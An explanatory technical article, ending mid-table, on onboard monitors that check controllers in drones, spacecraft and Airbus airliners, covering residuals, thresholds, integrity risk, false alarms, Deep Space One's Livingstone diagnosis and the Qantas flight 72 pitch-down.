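# Onboard monitors that check the controller of an autonomous system

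## What an onboard monitor checks and what makes a deviation unexplained

An onboard monitor is a program, circuit or trained model that runs inside an autonomous system, such as a drone, airliner, spacecraft, robot or software agent, and checks the system's controller. The controller makes the system's decisions, taking in measurements or instructions and issuing commands. The monitor compares some aspect of the controller with a reference (a limit, a prediction, past data, or anything else that represents correct behaviour) and raises an alarm when the two differ by too much. In many designs the alarm also triggers a response, such as switching to a simpler fallback controller.

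Engineers fit monitors because they cannot show in advance that a controller will always work. *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Goodloe and Pike, 2010), a survey for NASA, puts the target for flight-critical airliner electronics at no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate a rate that low, and in 2010 code-level mathematical proof was impractical for industrial designs. A monitor partly makes up for this because it has to check only the current run and can step in before that run ends in failure.

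### The parts, in a drone

A drone running ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software for drones and other vehicles, is a simple example with all of these parts. The machine is an airframe with motors. The controller is the flight software, which estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation and then commands the motors. It makes these estimates with an extended Kalman filter (EKF), an algorithm that predicts the drone's motion from its accelerometers and gyroscopes and corrects the prediction with GPS, compass and other readings.

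The monitor, documented in ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, reads three scores, for position, velocity and compass, each running from 0 (very trustworthy) to 1 (very untrustworthy). If any two stay above a threshold for one second while the drone is flying itself by GPS, the autopilot by default switches to a landing mode, which is the fallback controller. The drone then comes down roughly where it is, though a pilot can still steer it sideways. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, makes the general point that a safe stop does not finish the task.

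A monitor can check a controller's inputs, internal state or outputs. ArduPilot checks inputs by comparing each new GPS reading with the position that the motion sensors predict, and discards readings that are too far away. The failsafe checks internal state, since its scores come from the filter. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes an output monitor for a drone. It takes the accelerations that the controller plans, calculates a probability distribution over the resulting paths, and issues an alert when the chance of entering a no-fly zone passes a threshold. An output check like this works even on a learned controller whose internal workings nobody can interpret, but it comes late, because a fault may be present for some time before it changes a command. Input checks come earliest, but they don't show what the controller does with a sound input.

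A watchdog timer, which is more basic than any of these, is a countdown that the running program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the processor restarts. ArduPilot's *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump* says that a restart in flight "may or may not save the vehicle". The watchdog checks only that the program is still running, so a program that resets the timer on time but computes the wrong velocity will pass. Some designs reset the timer only after a set of self-tests, but then the self-tests do the additional checking, and they need their own reference.

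### What "expected" can mean

The simplest reference for expected behaviour is a fixed limit that an engineer sets beforehand, such as a bank angle under 45 degrees. This limit catches a command to roll the drone upside down. Fixed limits cannot catch a wrong value that is within the allowed range. For example, an airspeed sensor stuck at 15 metres per second passes the check even when the aircraft is about to stall.

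When the reference is a model, the expected value is what physics predicts from the last known state and the forces since then. If the GPS position jumps while the accelerometers measure no matching acceleration, one of them is wrong. ArduPilot shows the log of a real case in which interference, probably from a nearby radio tower, corrupted the GPS readings. The position and velocity scores rose above 0.8, and the vehicle switched to landing soon after. A model cannot catch an error that has also entered its prediction, and ArduPilot's filter can let one in. When the GPS disagrees with the prediction for long enough, usually about seven seconds, the filter resets its position and velocity to the GPS values. This is reasonable because motion sensors drift, but if the GPS is at fault, the reset makes the prediction match the faulty readings, and the disagreement disappears while the drone is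 in the wrong place.

The prediction can also go wrong without a GPS fault. In *EKF3 velocity divergence pre-arm*, the ArduPilot contributor tridge described an aircraft that rolled over on takeoff after the filter's velocity estimate had drifted far off while the aircraft sat on the ground. The GPS velocity looked fine. The scaled differences that feed the failsafe stayed low, so the failsafe did not trigger, the ground station received no warning and the pre-flight checks passed. Replaying the log through several older releases reproduced the error, so the flaw had been in the software for a long time.

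Past statistics are a looser kind of reference, where "expected" means resembling the data recorded during normal operation. They can catch problems for which nobody wrote a rule or an equation, such as an odd rhythm in the current that a motor draws. They cannot catch a fault that was already in the recordings. If the compass was mounted crooked during every recorded flight, the monitor will treat its skewed readings as normal. The monitor can also raise an alarm at anything new, even if it is harmless.

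A monitor can instead compare the controller with a second computation of the same quantity, and "expected" then means that the two agree. ArduPilot's *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching* describes filters that run in parallel, one for each set of motion sensors, each with a running error score. In a simulated test, the airspeed sensor feeding the active filter froze. When the plane sped up, that filter's score worsened and the autopilot switched to the other filter. This arrangement catches a stuck sensor that a fixed limit would miss, but only if each filter has its own airspeed sensor. By default, all the filters read the same one, so a fault there makes them all wrong together and triggers no alarm. The rollover shows a similar problem with software. The scores that compare parallel copies of the filter looked healthy, whereas the older EKF2 filter did not diverge when run on the same log.

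A disagreement also doesn't show which party is wrong. Goodloe and Pike describe a failure before the launch of Space Shuttle flight STS-124, when a diode broke in a unit that relayed sensor data to four redundant computers. Computer 4 received bad data from the unit, and the other three computers voted computer 4 out. Three seconds later the same thing happened to computer 2. When the crew on the ground queried the unit, computer 3 dropped out too. The scheme had removed three healthy computers and left the broken unit in service until engineers halted the launch and replaced the unit.

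The most demanding reference is a known mechanism. By this standard, an output is expected only if it came from a process that engineers understand and consider sound. Suppose a drone's barometer sticks at one reading during level flight. The altitude estimate is still correct, so limits, predictions and comparisons all pass, but a check on the mechanism would show that the estimate no longer depends on air pressure. Such a check cannot catch a mistake in the mechanism that people have approved. For example, a trace of the filter in the rollover could show every step running exactly as written.

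### Residuals, thresholds and delay

The residual is the difference between what the monitor observes and what the reference predicts, and it is only an indicator of a fault. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* distinguishes it from the fault, which is an unpermitted deviation in the system itself.

*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on how satellite-navigation receivers check their own signals, has a small example of how one becomes evidence of the other. Two instruments measure the same position along a line, and each has a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One reads 0 and the other reads 10. The best estimate is the average, 5, but working instruments should not be so far apart. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2, so the monitor computes

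t = (y₂ − y₁) / √2,

which follows the standard normal distribution when both instruments work, whatever the true position. Here t is about 7, a value that chance alone would produce on the order of once in a trillion tries.

The threshold is the value of t at which the monitor raises an alarm. With a threshold of 3, two working instruments cause about 27 false alarms (alarms when everything is working properly) in 10,000 readings. With a threshold of 5, they cause about six in ten million. But the higher threshold also allows larger missed faults, which are faults that raise no alarm in time. If one instrument develops a constant offset, a single reading has an even chance of raising an alarm once the offset reaches 4.2 with the lower threshold, or 7.1 with the higher one. If both instruments have the same offset, it cancels in the subtraction, so the monitor can't detect it at any threshold.

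ArduPilot users set this trade-off with a single threshold. At 0.6, the failsafe reacts quickly but can force a landing in the middle of an aggressive manoeuvre. Between 0.8 and 1.0, it triggers less often but later, so a drone with a bad compass flies further away before it starts to land.

The time to alert is the longest delay allowed between a fault and its alarm, and it depends on the machine. For a walking robot it is very short. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) tested a monitor that switches a humanoid to a balancing controller when a fall looks likely. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking. Under the hardest pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of failure, though some falls may have left less time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers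 to specify a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor, along with the signal, the decision rule and who has authority to resolve the event.

### Integrity risk

Satellite navigation for aircraft combines error, alarm and delay in one guarantee, a limit on integrity risk. Integrity risk is the probability that the position error exceeds an alert limit and no alert follows within the time to alert. *Advanced RAIM* gives the figures for LPV-200, a satellite-guided approach that takes an aircraft down to about 200 feet. The alert limits are 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, the time to alert is 6 seconds, and the integrity risk must stay below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in five million. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), from the European Space Agency's navigation encyclopedia, leaves the delay out of integrity risk and uses "integrity failure" for an error that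 lasts longer than the time to alert without an alarm. Of the two definitions of integrity risk, the one with the delay carries over to other monitors, as the probability that a fault goes unreported for longer than the time to alert.

Designers cannot meet this target by having the monitor raise alarms constantly, because false alarms count towards a separate limit on loss of service. For the same approach, the chance of losing the service for any reason must stay below 8 × 10⁻⁶ in each 15-second interval.

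In flight, of course, nobody knows the true position error. The receiver therefore computes a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed no more often than the guarantee permits, and treats the service as unavailable when that bound passes the alert limit. Behind the bound is a sum over everything that could be happening:

integrity risk = Σₖ P(error over the limit and no alert | Hₖ) × pₖ

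H₀ is the case with no fault, only ordinary noise. Each other hypothesis is a particular fault, such as excessive clock drift on one satellite, and pₖ is its probability. Since the size of a fault is unknown, the calculation uses the worst size for each one. The hypotheses must cover every possibility without overlap, so their probabilities add up to one.

The guarantee's weakest assumptions are that the list of faults is complete and that the probabilities are correct or too high. Engineers can estimate these probabilities for satellites from their service history. It is hard to see how they could do so for a neural network, since nobody has a complete list of the ways it can go wrong.

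### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a controller makes a million decisions and 10 of them are faulty. The monitor catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 0.1% of the correct decisions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Good decisions | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

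Of about 1,010 alarms, 9 or 10 are real, which is just under 1%. Catching every fault would barely change this, since only 10 of the 1,010 alarms would then be real. The false alarm rate matters more, and it would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for computer security. In his example, a small site produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are real. At one in 1,000, only around 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then. A lack of alarms is also misleading, because even an unplugged monitor would be right about 99.999% of the decisions in the table.

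A person who sorts alarms can throw out most of the false ones, though this takes time and attention. Without that person, the system has to act on an alarm or ignore it. If the drone acts on every alarm, it makes about a hundred needless landings for every justified one, and some of the needless landings will be over water or a road. Duracz and colleagues warn that needless corrections can destabilise a system that would otherwise have stayed safe. If the designers raise the threshold instead, they miss more faults. Worse, when nobody looks into the alarms afterwards, nobody learns which were false, so the designers can't tell from operation whether the threshold is set well.

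Requiring alarms to persist can help a great deal. If the monitor in the example had to flag the same decision on two independent checks, it would raise about 1 false alarm and catch 9 of the 10 faults. However, checks may not be independent in practice. ArduPilot requires two high scores over a full second, which filters out brief noise, but a hard turn can raise several scores at once and keep them high.

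### Which deviations are unexplained

A human operator, had one been present, would have asked why the residual was large. A hard turn is a rare but normal event in which the estimate briefly lags behind the motion, though nothing is broken. A GPS position that jumps while the accelerometers register no sudden motion is a fault with a known signature, so engineers can write the response to it in advance. An unexplained deviation is a departure from the reference that no normal condition or known fault accounts for. For example, a drone's velocity estimate might slowly drift away from the GPS on a calm day while every sensor passes its own tests.

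Whether a deviation is unexplained depends on which faults are on the monitor's list. *Advanced RAIM* mentions a case in GLONASS, the Russian satellite-navigation system, in which successive clock adjustments left some satellites on one time reference and the rest on another. Many aviation receivers allow for only one faulty satellite at a time, so nothing on their lists fits this case. Newer designs also list faults that affect many satellites together, so their lists cover it.

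The integrity formula has no term for unexplained deviations because its hypotheses must cover every possibility. A deviation that fits none of them is therefore evidence that the list is incomplete, which weakens the guarantee for the present flight and every later one. Nobody could have prepared a specific remedy for such a deviation, so the system can only respond with general caution. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes a graded response in which a first breach narrows the actions open to the system, persistent breaches bring in a more conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state makes the system wait for a human to authorise its next action. A system that operates alone cannot use that final step. The drone's failsafe does not try to distinguish between cases, and with its default settings it lands the drone in response to a hard turn as well as a radio tower.

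## Fault diagnosis on board Deep Space One and Earth Observing-1

The drone's failsafe can respond to a hard turn and a radio tower in the same way because landing is usually acceptable in both cases. A spacecraft can't fall back on landing, and the right response depends on which part has failed. Ground controllers normally diagnose the fault from data the spacecraft sends down. In May 1999, NASA let software do this on board Deep Space One, a probe launched in 1998 to test new technology.

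The software was an AI system called the Remote Agent. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the project's own report, describes its three parts. A planner turned goals from the ground, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke each task into commands and sent them one at a time. Livingstone, the diagnosis program, read every command as it went out, compared the sensor readings with what the command should have produced, and reported the state of each device to the executive. If a device failed, Livingstone also proposed a repair. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into standby and requested a new plan that allowed for the failure.

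The planner and the executive made up the controller, and Livingstone was a monitor that used a model of the spacecraft's hardware as its reference. It could check whether the devices had obeyed a command, but not whether the command was a good one or whether a necessary command was missing.

### From a contradiction to a diagnosis

Livingstone's model gives each component a set of normal and faulty modes, each with constraints that describe how the component behaves in that mode. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) uses the example of a valve driver, the electronics that operate a valve. A driver that is on passes an "open" command to the valve, while one that is off passes nothing. Each change of mode also has a prior probability, which is how likely the change is before sensor readings are considered.

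Livingstone's model represents each sensor's output only as a coarse range, such as low, normal or high. Small programs sort the outputs into these ranges, so these programs contain all of the scheme's thresholds.

Suppose that a valve connects a pressurised tank to a pipe, and a sensor measures the pressure in the pipe. The executive commands the valve to open. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the likeliest combinations of modes are these:

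| Valve | Sensor | Prior probability | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 0.983 | Normal |
| Stuck closed | Works | 0.0099 | Low |
| Works | Stuck low | 0.0049 | Low |
| Unknown fault | Works | 0.0010 | Any |
| Works | Unknown fault | 0.0010 | Any |

Livingstone starts with the most likely combination, in which both parts work, and predicts a normal reading. But the sensor reads low, so the assumptions that the valve works and that the sensor works cannot both be true. This pair of assumptions is called a conflict. The search skips every combination that contains the conflict and tries the most likely one left, in which the valve is stuck closed. This combination predicts a low reading, which matches the evidence, so it becomes the leading diagnosis. A sensor that is stuck low would also explain the reading, but is half as likely.

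A whole spacecraft has too many possible combinations of component modes for the program to try them all. Williams and Nayak's model of a simulated Saturn probe had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 10⁴³ combinations. Because each conflict rules out a huge number of these at once, Livingstone checked only 4 to 16 combinations per diagnosis in seven failure tests, and took at most 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. It usually ended up with two explanations, because spacecraft save weight by carrying few sensors. To stay fast, Livingstone keeps only the likely explanations from one step to the next, so it can drop an unlikely one that later turns out to be right.

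The theory comes from two papers published in 1987. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* posed the general problem of using a description of a system to find the components whose failure would explain an observation that conflicts with how the system should behave. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, by de Kleer and Williams, presented a program that solves this problem using only the structure of a device and the function of each part. Williams later co-wrote Livingstone.

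In this theory, a set of components C is a conflict if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {ok(c) : c ∈ C} is inconsistent,

where SD is the description of the system, OBS is the set of observations and ok(c) is the assumption that component c works. A conflict is minimal if no smaller conflict lies inside it. As *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) sets out, a minimal diagnosis is then a smallest set of components that includes at least one member of every minimal conflict, with nothing to spare.

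To see why this is useful, suppose a second pressure sensor on the same pipe reads normal while the original still reads low. The valve and the original sensor still form a conflict, and the two sensors now form another, since two working sensors on one pipe should agree. The original sensor belongs to both conflicts, so its failure alone explains both. The only other minimal diagnosis is that the valve and the new sensor have both failed. With the probabilities in the table, a stuck original sensor is about 500 times as likely as a stuck valve combined with an unknown fault in the new sensor. The extra reading therefore makes a valve failure, previously the most likely explanation, very unlikely.

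### The unknown mode

If the second sensor is absent and the first reads above the pressure in the tank, only the unknown mode fits. A working valve would give a normal reading, and a stuck valve or a stuck sensor would give a low one. The unknown mode has no constraints, so it is consistent with any reading. Livingstone's designers put this mode in most of their component models so that the program could detect a failure that nobody had foreseen. In this example, it leaves two almost equally likely explanations, an unknown fault in the valve or one in the sensor.

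This is a formal version of an unexplained deviation. The integrity guarantee for satellite navigation holds only if the list of faults is complete. Adding "anything else" completes such a list by definition, but someone still has to give "anything else" a probability. In tests on standard electronic circuits, Williams and Nayak set it to 0.002, compared with 0.099 for a component output stuck at one value. They also needed the probability that an unknown fault would produce the observed reading, and they left that for further research. Livingstone ranks explanations by their prior probabilities and uses the readings only to rule explanations out.

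As a result, the monitor assigns a new kind of fault to the unknown mode only if the readings fit none of the known faults. If the pipe in the example had sprung a leak, which is not in the model, the pressure would be low and the monitor would wrongly diagnose a stuck valve. Because that diagnosis would explain the low pressure, there would be no sign that the real fault was outside the model.

Some parts of Deep Space One had no unknown mode in Livingstone's model. The three power buses, which distribute electricity, had only a normal mode because the engineers considered a bus failure too unlikely and too fatal to include. This was a sensible way to save effort, but if a bus had failed, Livingstone could only have attributed the fault to something else.

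A system can do little once one of its components is in the unknown mode. Livingstone finds repairs by searching the model for the optimal commands to achieve the current goal. Since the model predicts nothing about a component in the unknown mode, Livingstone cannot guarantee that any command to that component will work, so the repair has to achieve the goal without it. Williams and Nayak describe a spacecraft with two main engines. If one fails, the spacecraft switches to the other by firing explosive valves, each of which works only once. If no repair can avoid the component, the executive can request a plan that does not need it. If that fails too, the executive can only wait in standby for help.

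### Five days in May

The team could not count on a real fault occurring during the experiment, so it seeded faults by feeding the Remote Agent false readings that matched particular failures. Deep Space One's ordinary fault protection stayed active as a fallback. The team set the Remote Agent to react slightly earlier than the fault protection, which would end the experiment and take over if the Remote Agent did not fix a problem quickly enough.

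The Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May. Almost at once, people on the ground compared the planner's progress with a test run on a ground computer and saw that the planner in flight was backtracking far more. The cause turned out to be harmless. The two computers had different lists of asteroids to photograph, so the planner in flight was solving a slightly different problem.

In that run, the readings from the camera's power switch showed it stuck on. The design called for Livingstone and the executive to try repeatedly to turn it off, then declare the switch permanently stuck and request a new plan with the camera left on. The new plan followed as intended. The scenario also included a device that stopped communicating on the data bus, for which the remedy was a reset, and a thruster valve stuck closed. Livingstone could infer from the error in the spacecraft's orientation that one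 of two valves had stuck, but not which one. It could still recommend a different steering mode that would work in either case.

These seeded faults were all modes already in Livingstone's model, and the false readings were consistent with them. They tested whether the program could recognise and work around the failures its designers had described, but did not test the unknown mode.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, about 20 hours into the run, the ground team noticed that the Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the ion engine. The plan had stopped advancing, but the spacecraft was in no danger. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run. By late afternoon, the team had found the cause, a deadlock between two tasks inside the executive.

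Havelund, Lowry and colleagues reconstruct the failure in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. One task checked whether a new event had occurred and, if not, slept until one did. In flight, an event came between the check and the sleep, so the task missed it and slept. The other task, which produced those events, was waiting for an event from the sleeping task, so neither could continue. The programmers had left out the protection that keeps anything else from happening between the check and the sleep.

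The error required such exact timing that it never appeared in more than 300 hours of system testing on the ground. Havelund and colleagues had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive two years earlier. They had used a model checker, a tool that works through every order in which a simplified program's tasks can run. The faulty flight code was written after that study ended, and nobody repeated the study.

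The Remote Agent ran again on Friday 21 May, for a six-hour scenario with three more simulated failures. The engineers had a correction for the deadlock, but the project chose not to send it because they had not had time to test it properly and the error was unlikely to recur so soon. The deadlock did not recur, but a message about the state of the ion engine was lost between the flight software and the Remote Agent. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that the agent, lacking confirmation, correctly stopped sending the engine's start-up commands. Its estimate of the engine's state was now wrong, but this did no harm, and the run met its remaining objectives. Repeating each reading regularly would have prevented the mismatch, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of an experiment.

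### Why Livingstone could not see the deadlock

Bernard and colleagues list everything in Livingstone's model: the ion engine, the thrusters and their valves, a fuel tank, power switches, data-bus equipment, sensors, and the physics of how the spacecraft turns. The list does not include the planner or the executive, so Livingstone could not diagnose a deadlock in the executive. It could not assign the executive the unknown mode either, because only components in the model can have that mode.

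Livingstone's method would also have missed the deadlock. It compares readings with the expected effects of the commands that the executive has sent. The last relevant command had told the engine to thrust, and the engine was thrusting, so every reading matched its prediction. The fault was that the executive never sent a command it should have sent. The telemetry also showed that the agent was still running, so a simple watchdog would not have detected the fault either.

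A much simpler monitor, such as a separate timer, could have caught the problem by raising an alarm if the engine was still running after the stop time in the plan. It could have done this without diagnosing why the command was missing. Instead, people on the ground caught the problem because they knew what should have happened by Tuesday morning.

### Four anomalies on Earth Observing-1

NASA's next major experiment of this kind was the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, a software agent that began running on the Earth Observing-1 satellite in 2003. It looked for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods in the satellite's images and scheduled further pictures of them. According to *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, the software was designed in layers, each of which checked the one above. A planner checked requests from the image-analysis software. An executive checked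 the planner's activities, testing the conditions for each command before sending it and looking for the expected effect afterwards. The satellite's original flight software could reject a dangerous command from any source, including the ground.

One hazard was that an instrument could overheat if nothing turned it off. The planner always scheduled the "off" command within a set time of the "on" command. The executive separately timed the instrument and turned it off if it stayed on too long, and the flight software, one layer below, did the same. This protects against the kind of failure that stopped the Remote Agent, because the flight software would still turn the instrument off if the planner and the executive both froze.

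Tran and colleagues report four anomalies in detail. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the table does not show how often such anomalies occurred.

| Date | What the software detected | What it did | What people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2004 | An image-processing step seemed to time out | Blocked one later step and cancelled another | The step had succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's timekeeping hid this |
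| 15 July 2004 | Transmitter voltage or current was wrong | Refused to send images down or erase them | The rule was wrong, since these values mean nothing until the transmitter is on |
| 31 January 2005 | The transmitter was already on | Dropped the next ground contact from the plan | Operators had turned it on by hand for an unscheduled contact |
| 26 February 2005 | A camera cover had not closed | Sent the command to close it again | The cover had closed, but a busy processor missed the confirmation |

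In all four cases, the software detected a mismatch but the hardware was not broken, so all four were false alarms about the hardware. People found the causes, usually by going through log files after a warning had appeared or an expected event had not happened. The software responded cautiously, which sometimes helped. In July 2004, for instance, it had not erased the images, so they were still there when the operators started the transmission by hand.

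That case is also the most worrying one for a system without operators. The rule required the transmitter to show the right voltage and current before it could be turned on, which was impossible while it was off. Testing missed the error because the ground simulator had no transmitter and always showed the values of one that was on. Without intervention, the executive would have blocked every later transmission for the same reason, and each block would have looked like a sound safety decision.

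For the January and July cases, the engineers deleted the constraint that had caused the problem. For the April and February cases, Tran and colleagues suggested checking more than one record before deciding that a command had failed, much like using the second pressure sensor in the example.

A newer version of Livingstone began flying on the satellite in late 2004, five years after the deadlock, but it was not running during any of these anomalies. It would not have helped much if it had been, because its model still left out the planner and the executive, the software that made the decisions. Tran and colleagues say that the model covered only the spacecraft, so Livingstone would not detect problems inside either program.

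### Safe mode and interstellar probes

When a spacecraft's fault protection finds a dangerous condition, it can put the craft into safe mode. On Earth Observing-1, this meant running a fixed sequence of commands that stabilised the satellite until people could assess it. If power ran low, for example, the flight software shut down non-essential equipment and turned the satellite to get as much sunlight as possible. Safe mode does not require a diagnosis, which people on the ground make later, so it works about as well for an unexplained deviation as for a familiar one.

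An anomaly on 6 May 1999 sent Deep Space One into safe mode, 11 days before the Remote Agent took over. The team needed about a week to recover fully, and the experiment lost part of its schedule. A delay that long is tolerable while a spacecraft is coasting between planets, but not during a manoeuvre that has to happen at a particular moment, such as braking into orbit around Saturn. Engineers traditionally design the sequences for such manoeuvres to continue through faults without entering safe mode, but the analysis is expensive, so they do it only for the critical parts of a mission.

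A probe to another star would face this problem for its whole journey. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) point out that existing probes wait for instructions when they encounter anything new, and that the communication delay rules this out at Alpha Centauri. A radio signal takes more than four years to get there, so the probe would wait almost nine years for a reply. If it went into safe mode just before braking, it would fly past the star years before the reply arrived.

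Hein and Baxter want a probe's onboard AI to handle faults and maintenance, and they suggest carrying raw material and a 3D printer to make spare parts. This would give the probe more repair options, including for some components it would otherwise have to do without, but it would still have to work out which component to replace. They also argue that an AI trained before launch would perform poorly in conditions unlike its training data, and an unforeseen fault is likely to produce such conditions.

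## Command and monitor channels in Airbus flight control computers

The monitors on Airbus airliners check the controller's decisions, which Livingstone does not do. In each flight control computer, a second channel repeats the first channel's calculation and compares the results.

This check has to be automatic even though pilots are on board, because a wrong command can injure people before anyone reacts. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched its nose down without crew input. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how the two channels work and why they let the false command through.

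### Two channels in each computer

The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers. One primary computer acts as the master and computes the orders for all the control surfaces. For each surface, one of the five computers then drives the actuators that move it. Primary computer 1 normally drives the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. If it fails, primary computer 2 takes over, followed by the two secondary computers. Primary computer 3 can compute orders for the elevators when it is the master, but it cannot drive them.

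Each computer has a command channel, which is the controller, and a monitor channel. The two channels have separate processors, power supplies, memories, and input and output circuits. The monitor channel takes its own readings from the sensors and does the same computation as the command channel, and its result is the reference for two comparisons.

One check compares the orders that the command and monitor channels compute in the master computer. If they differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the master shuts down and another primary computer replaces it. The other check compares the surface position computed by the monitor channel with the actual position of the surface or its actuator. If that difference lasts, the computer stops driving the surface but keeps its other functions. The second check reacts after a much shorter time than the first.

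Some delay is necessary because the channels' clocks are deliberately not synchronised. The two channels sample the sensors at slightly different moments, which makes the monitoring more robust, according to the ATSB. When a reading changes quickly, their results therefore differ for an instant even if everything works.

This design is good at catching hardware faults. If a processor miscalculates or an actuator jams, the two values being compared will differ. The design also gives some protection against programming errors, since different teams developed the software for the two channels. However, both teams worked from the same specification. If the specification is wrong and both teams follow it correctly, the two channels will compute the same wrong command and the comparison will not detect the error.

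### The 1.2-second hold

The error on flight 72 was in the rules for handling angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the A330's computers automatically push the nose down when the angle passes a limit. This requires a reliable measurement of the angle.

Three sensor units each supply an air data value to the flight control computers. Every 40 milliseconds, the computers compare the three values with their median. If one unit's value differs from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, the computers ignore that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

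For most measurements, the computers use the median sensor value, so a single wild value has no effect. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two sensors on the right can give similar but wrong readings. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side.

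An extreme value affects an average more than a median, so Airbus added further protection. The computers limited how fast the average could change. If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers also held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Airbus considered this the longest time that the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the computers then had to take a new reading. For that one reading, they averaged the values from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with the median or limiting the change.

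These rules handled nearly every kind of bad data. A brief spike was over before the hold ended. If a unit jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the computers rejected it after 1 second, before the hold ended, and used unit 3 instead. The rules failed only if one spike started a hold and a second spike was present 1.2 seconds later, with neither lasting long enough for the computers to reject the unit.

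### From 2.3 degrees to 26

At 12:40:26 local time, while Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet, sensor unit 1 began sending false values for all its measurements. The unit's processor was intermittently combining the value of one measurement with the label of another. The unit's built-in tests marked most of its inertial data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid, but they did not mark the air data, so the unit sent the spikes in angle of attack as valid readings.

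For two minutes, the flight control computers filtered these spikes out. Then two of them arrived with the wrong spacing. Airbus later reconstructed the event in a simulator:

| Time from the start of the first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | False spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, the second spike | 2.3° | 26°, the average |
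| About 1.6 seconds | Spike ends | 2.3° | Starts falling gradually from 26° |

The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26. At that angle, two automatic protections activated. Stall protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a second mechanism, which counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed, commanded another 6. The total of 10 degrees was close to the most that the two could command. A false value above 30 degrees would have done less harm, because the system would have switched to a simpler set of rules without the stall protection.

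The simulation matched the recorded elevator movement when the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds past the end of the hold. The whole spike must have been shorter than 1 second, because otherwise the computers would have rejected the unit. Once the spike stopped, the limit on the rate of change, which normally softens a false jump, kept the false value from dropping back immediately. The protections therefore stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect.

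The aircraft descended 690 feet in 23 seconds. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling, including many of the 60 or more passengers seated with their seat belts undone. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

### Why the monitor channel agreed

The monitor channel read the same three sensor units as the command channel. It received the first spike and started its own 1.2-second hold. The second spike was present when the hold ended, so the monitor also calculated an angle of attack of 26 degrees and the same nose-down elevator command. Because both channels made the same error, the command passed the monitor's check. Researchers have measured how often such shared errors occur in other software.

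Even so, the monitor channel did raise an alarm, about two seconds after the pitch-down began, according to the ATSB's reconstruction. The small difference between the two channels' clocks was enough for the monitor channel to detect the elevators as out of position. Suppose the monitor channel ran 20 milliseconds behind the command channel. For the first 20 milliseconds after the hold, the command channel would use 26 degrees while the monitor channel still used 2.3. The two would then agree while the spike lasted. Afterwards, both values would fall gradually to 2.3, but the command channel's would start falling first, so they would differ slightly for longer than 20 milliseconds.

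The residual therefore measured the time lag between two channels computing the same wrong command. If their clocks had been perfectly synchronised, the channels would probably have agreed throughout and raised no alarm. The monitor reacted to the fault only when the command was nearly over and people had already hit the ceiling, but this alarm would still be counted as a success if only alarms were tallied.

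### One computer after another

The alarm set off a series of handovers between computers:

| Local time | Event | Master afterwards | Elevators driven by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:42:27 | First pitch-down | Primary 1 | Primary 1 |
| 12:42:29 | Primary 1 loses the elevators | Primary 3 | Primary 2 |
| 12:42:30 | Primary 3 shuts down | Primary 2 | Primary 2 |
| 12:44:31 | Crew restart primary 3 | Primary 2 | Primary 2 |
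| 12:45:08 | Second pitch-down | Primary 2 | Primary 2 |
| 12:45:09 | Primary 2 loses the elevators | Primary 3 | Secondary 1 |
| 12:45:10 | Primary 3 shuts down again | Primary 1 | Secondary 1 |

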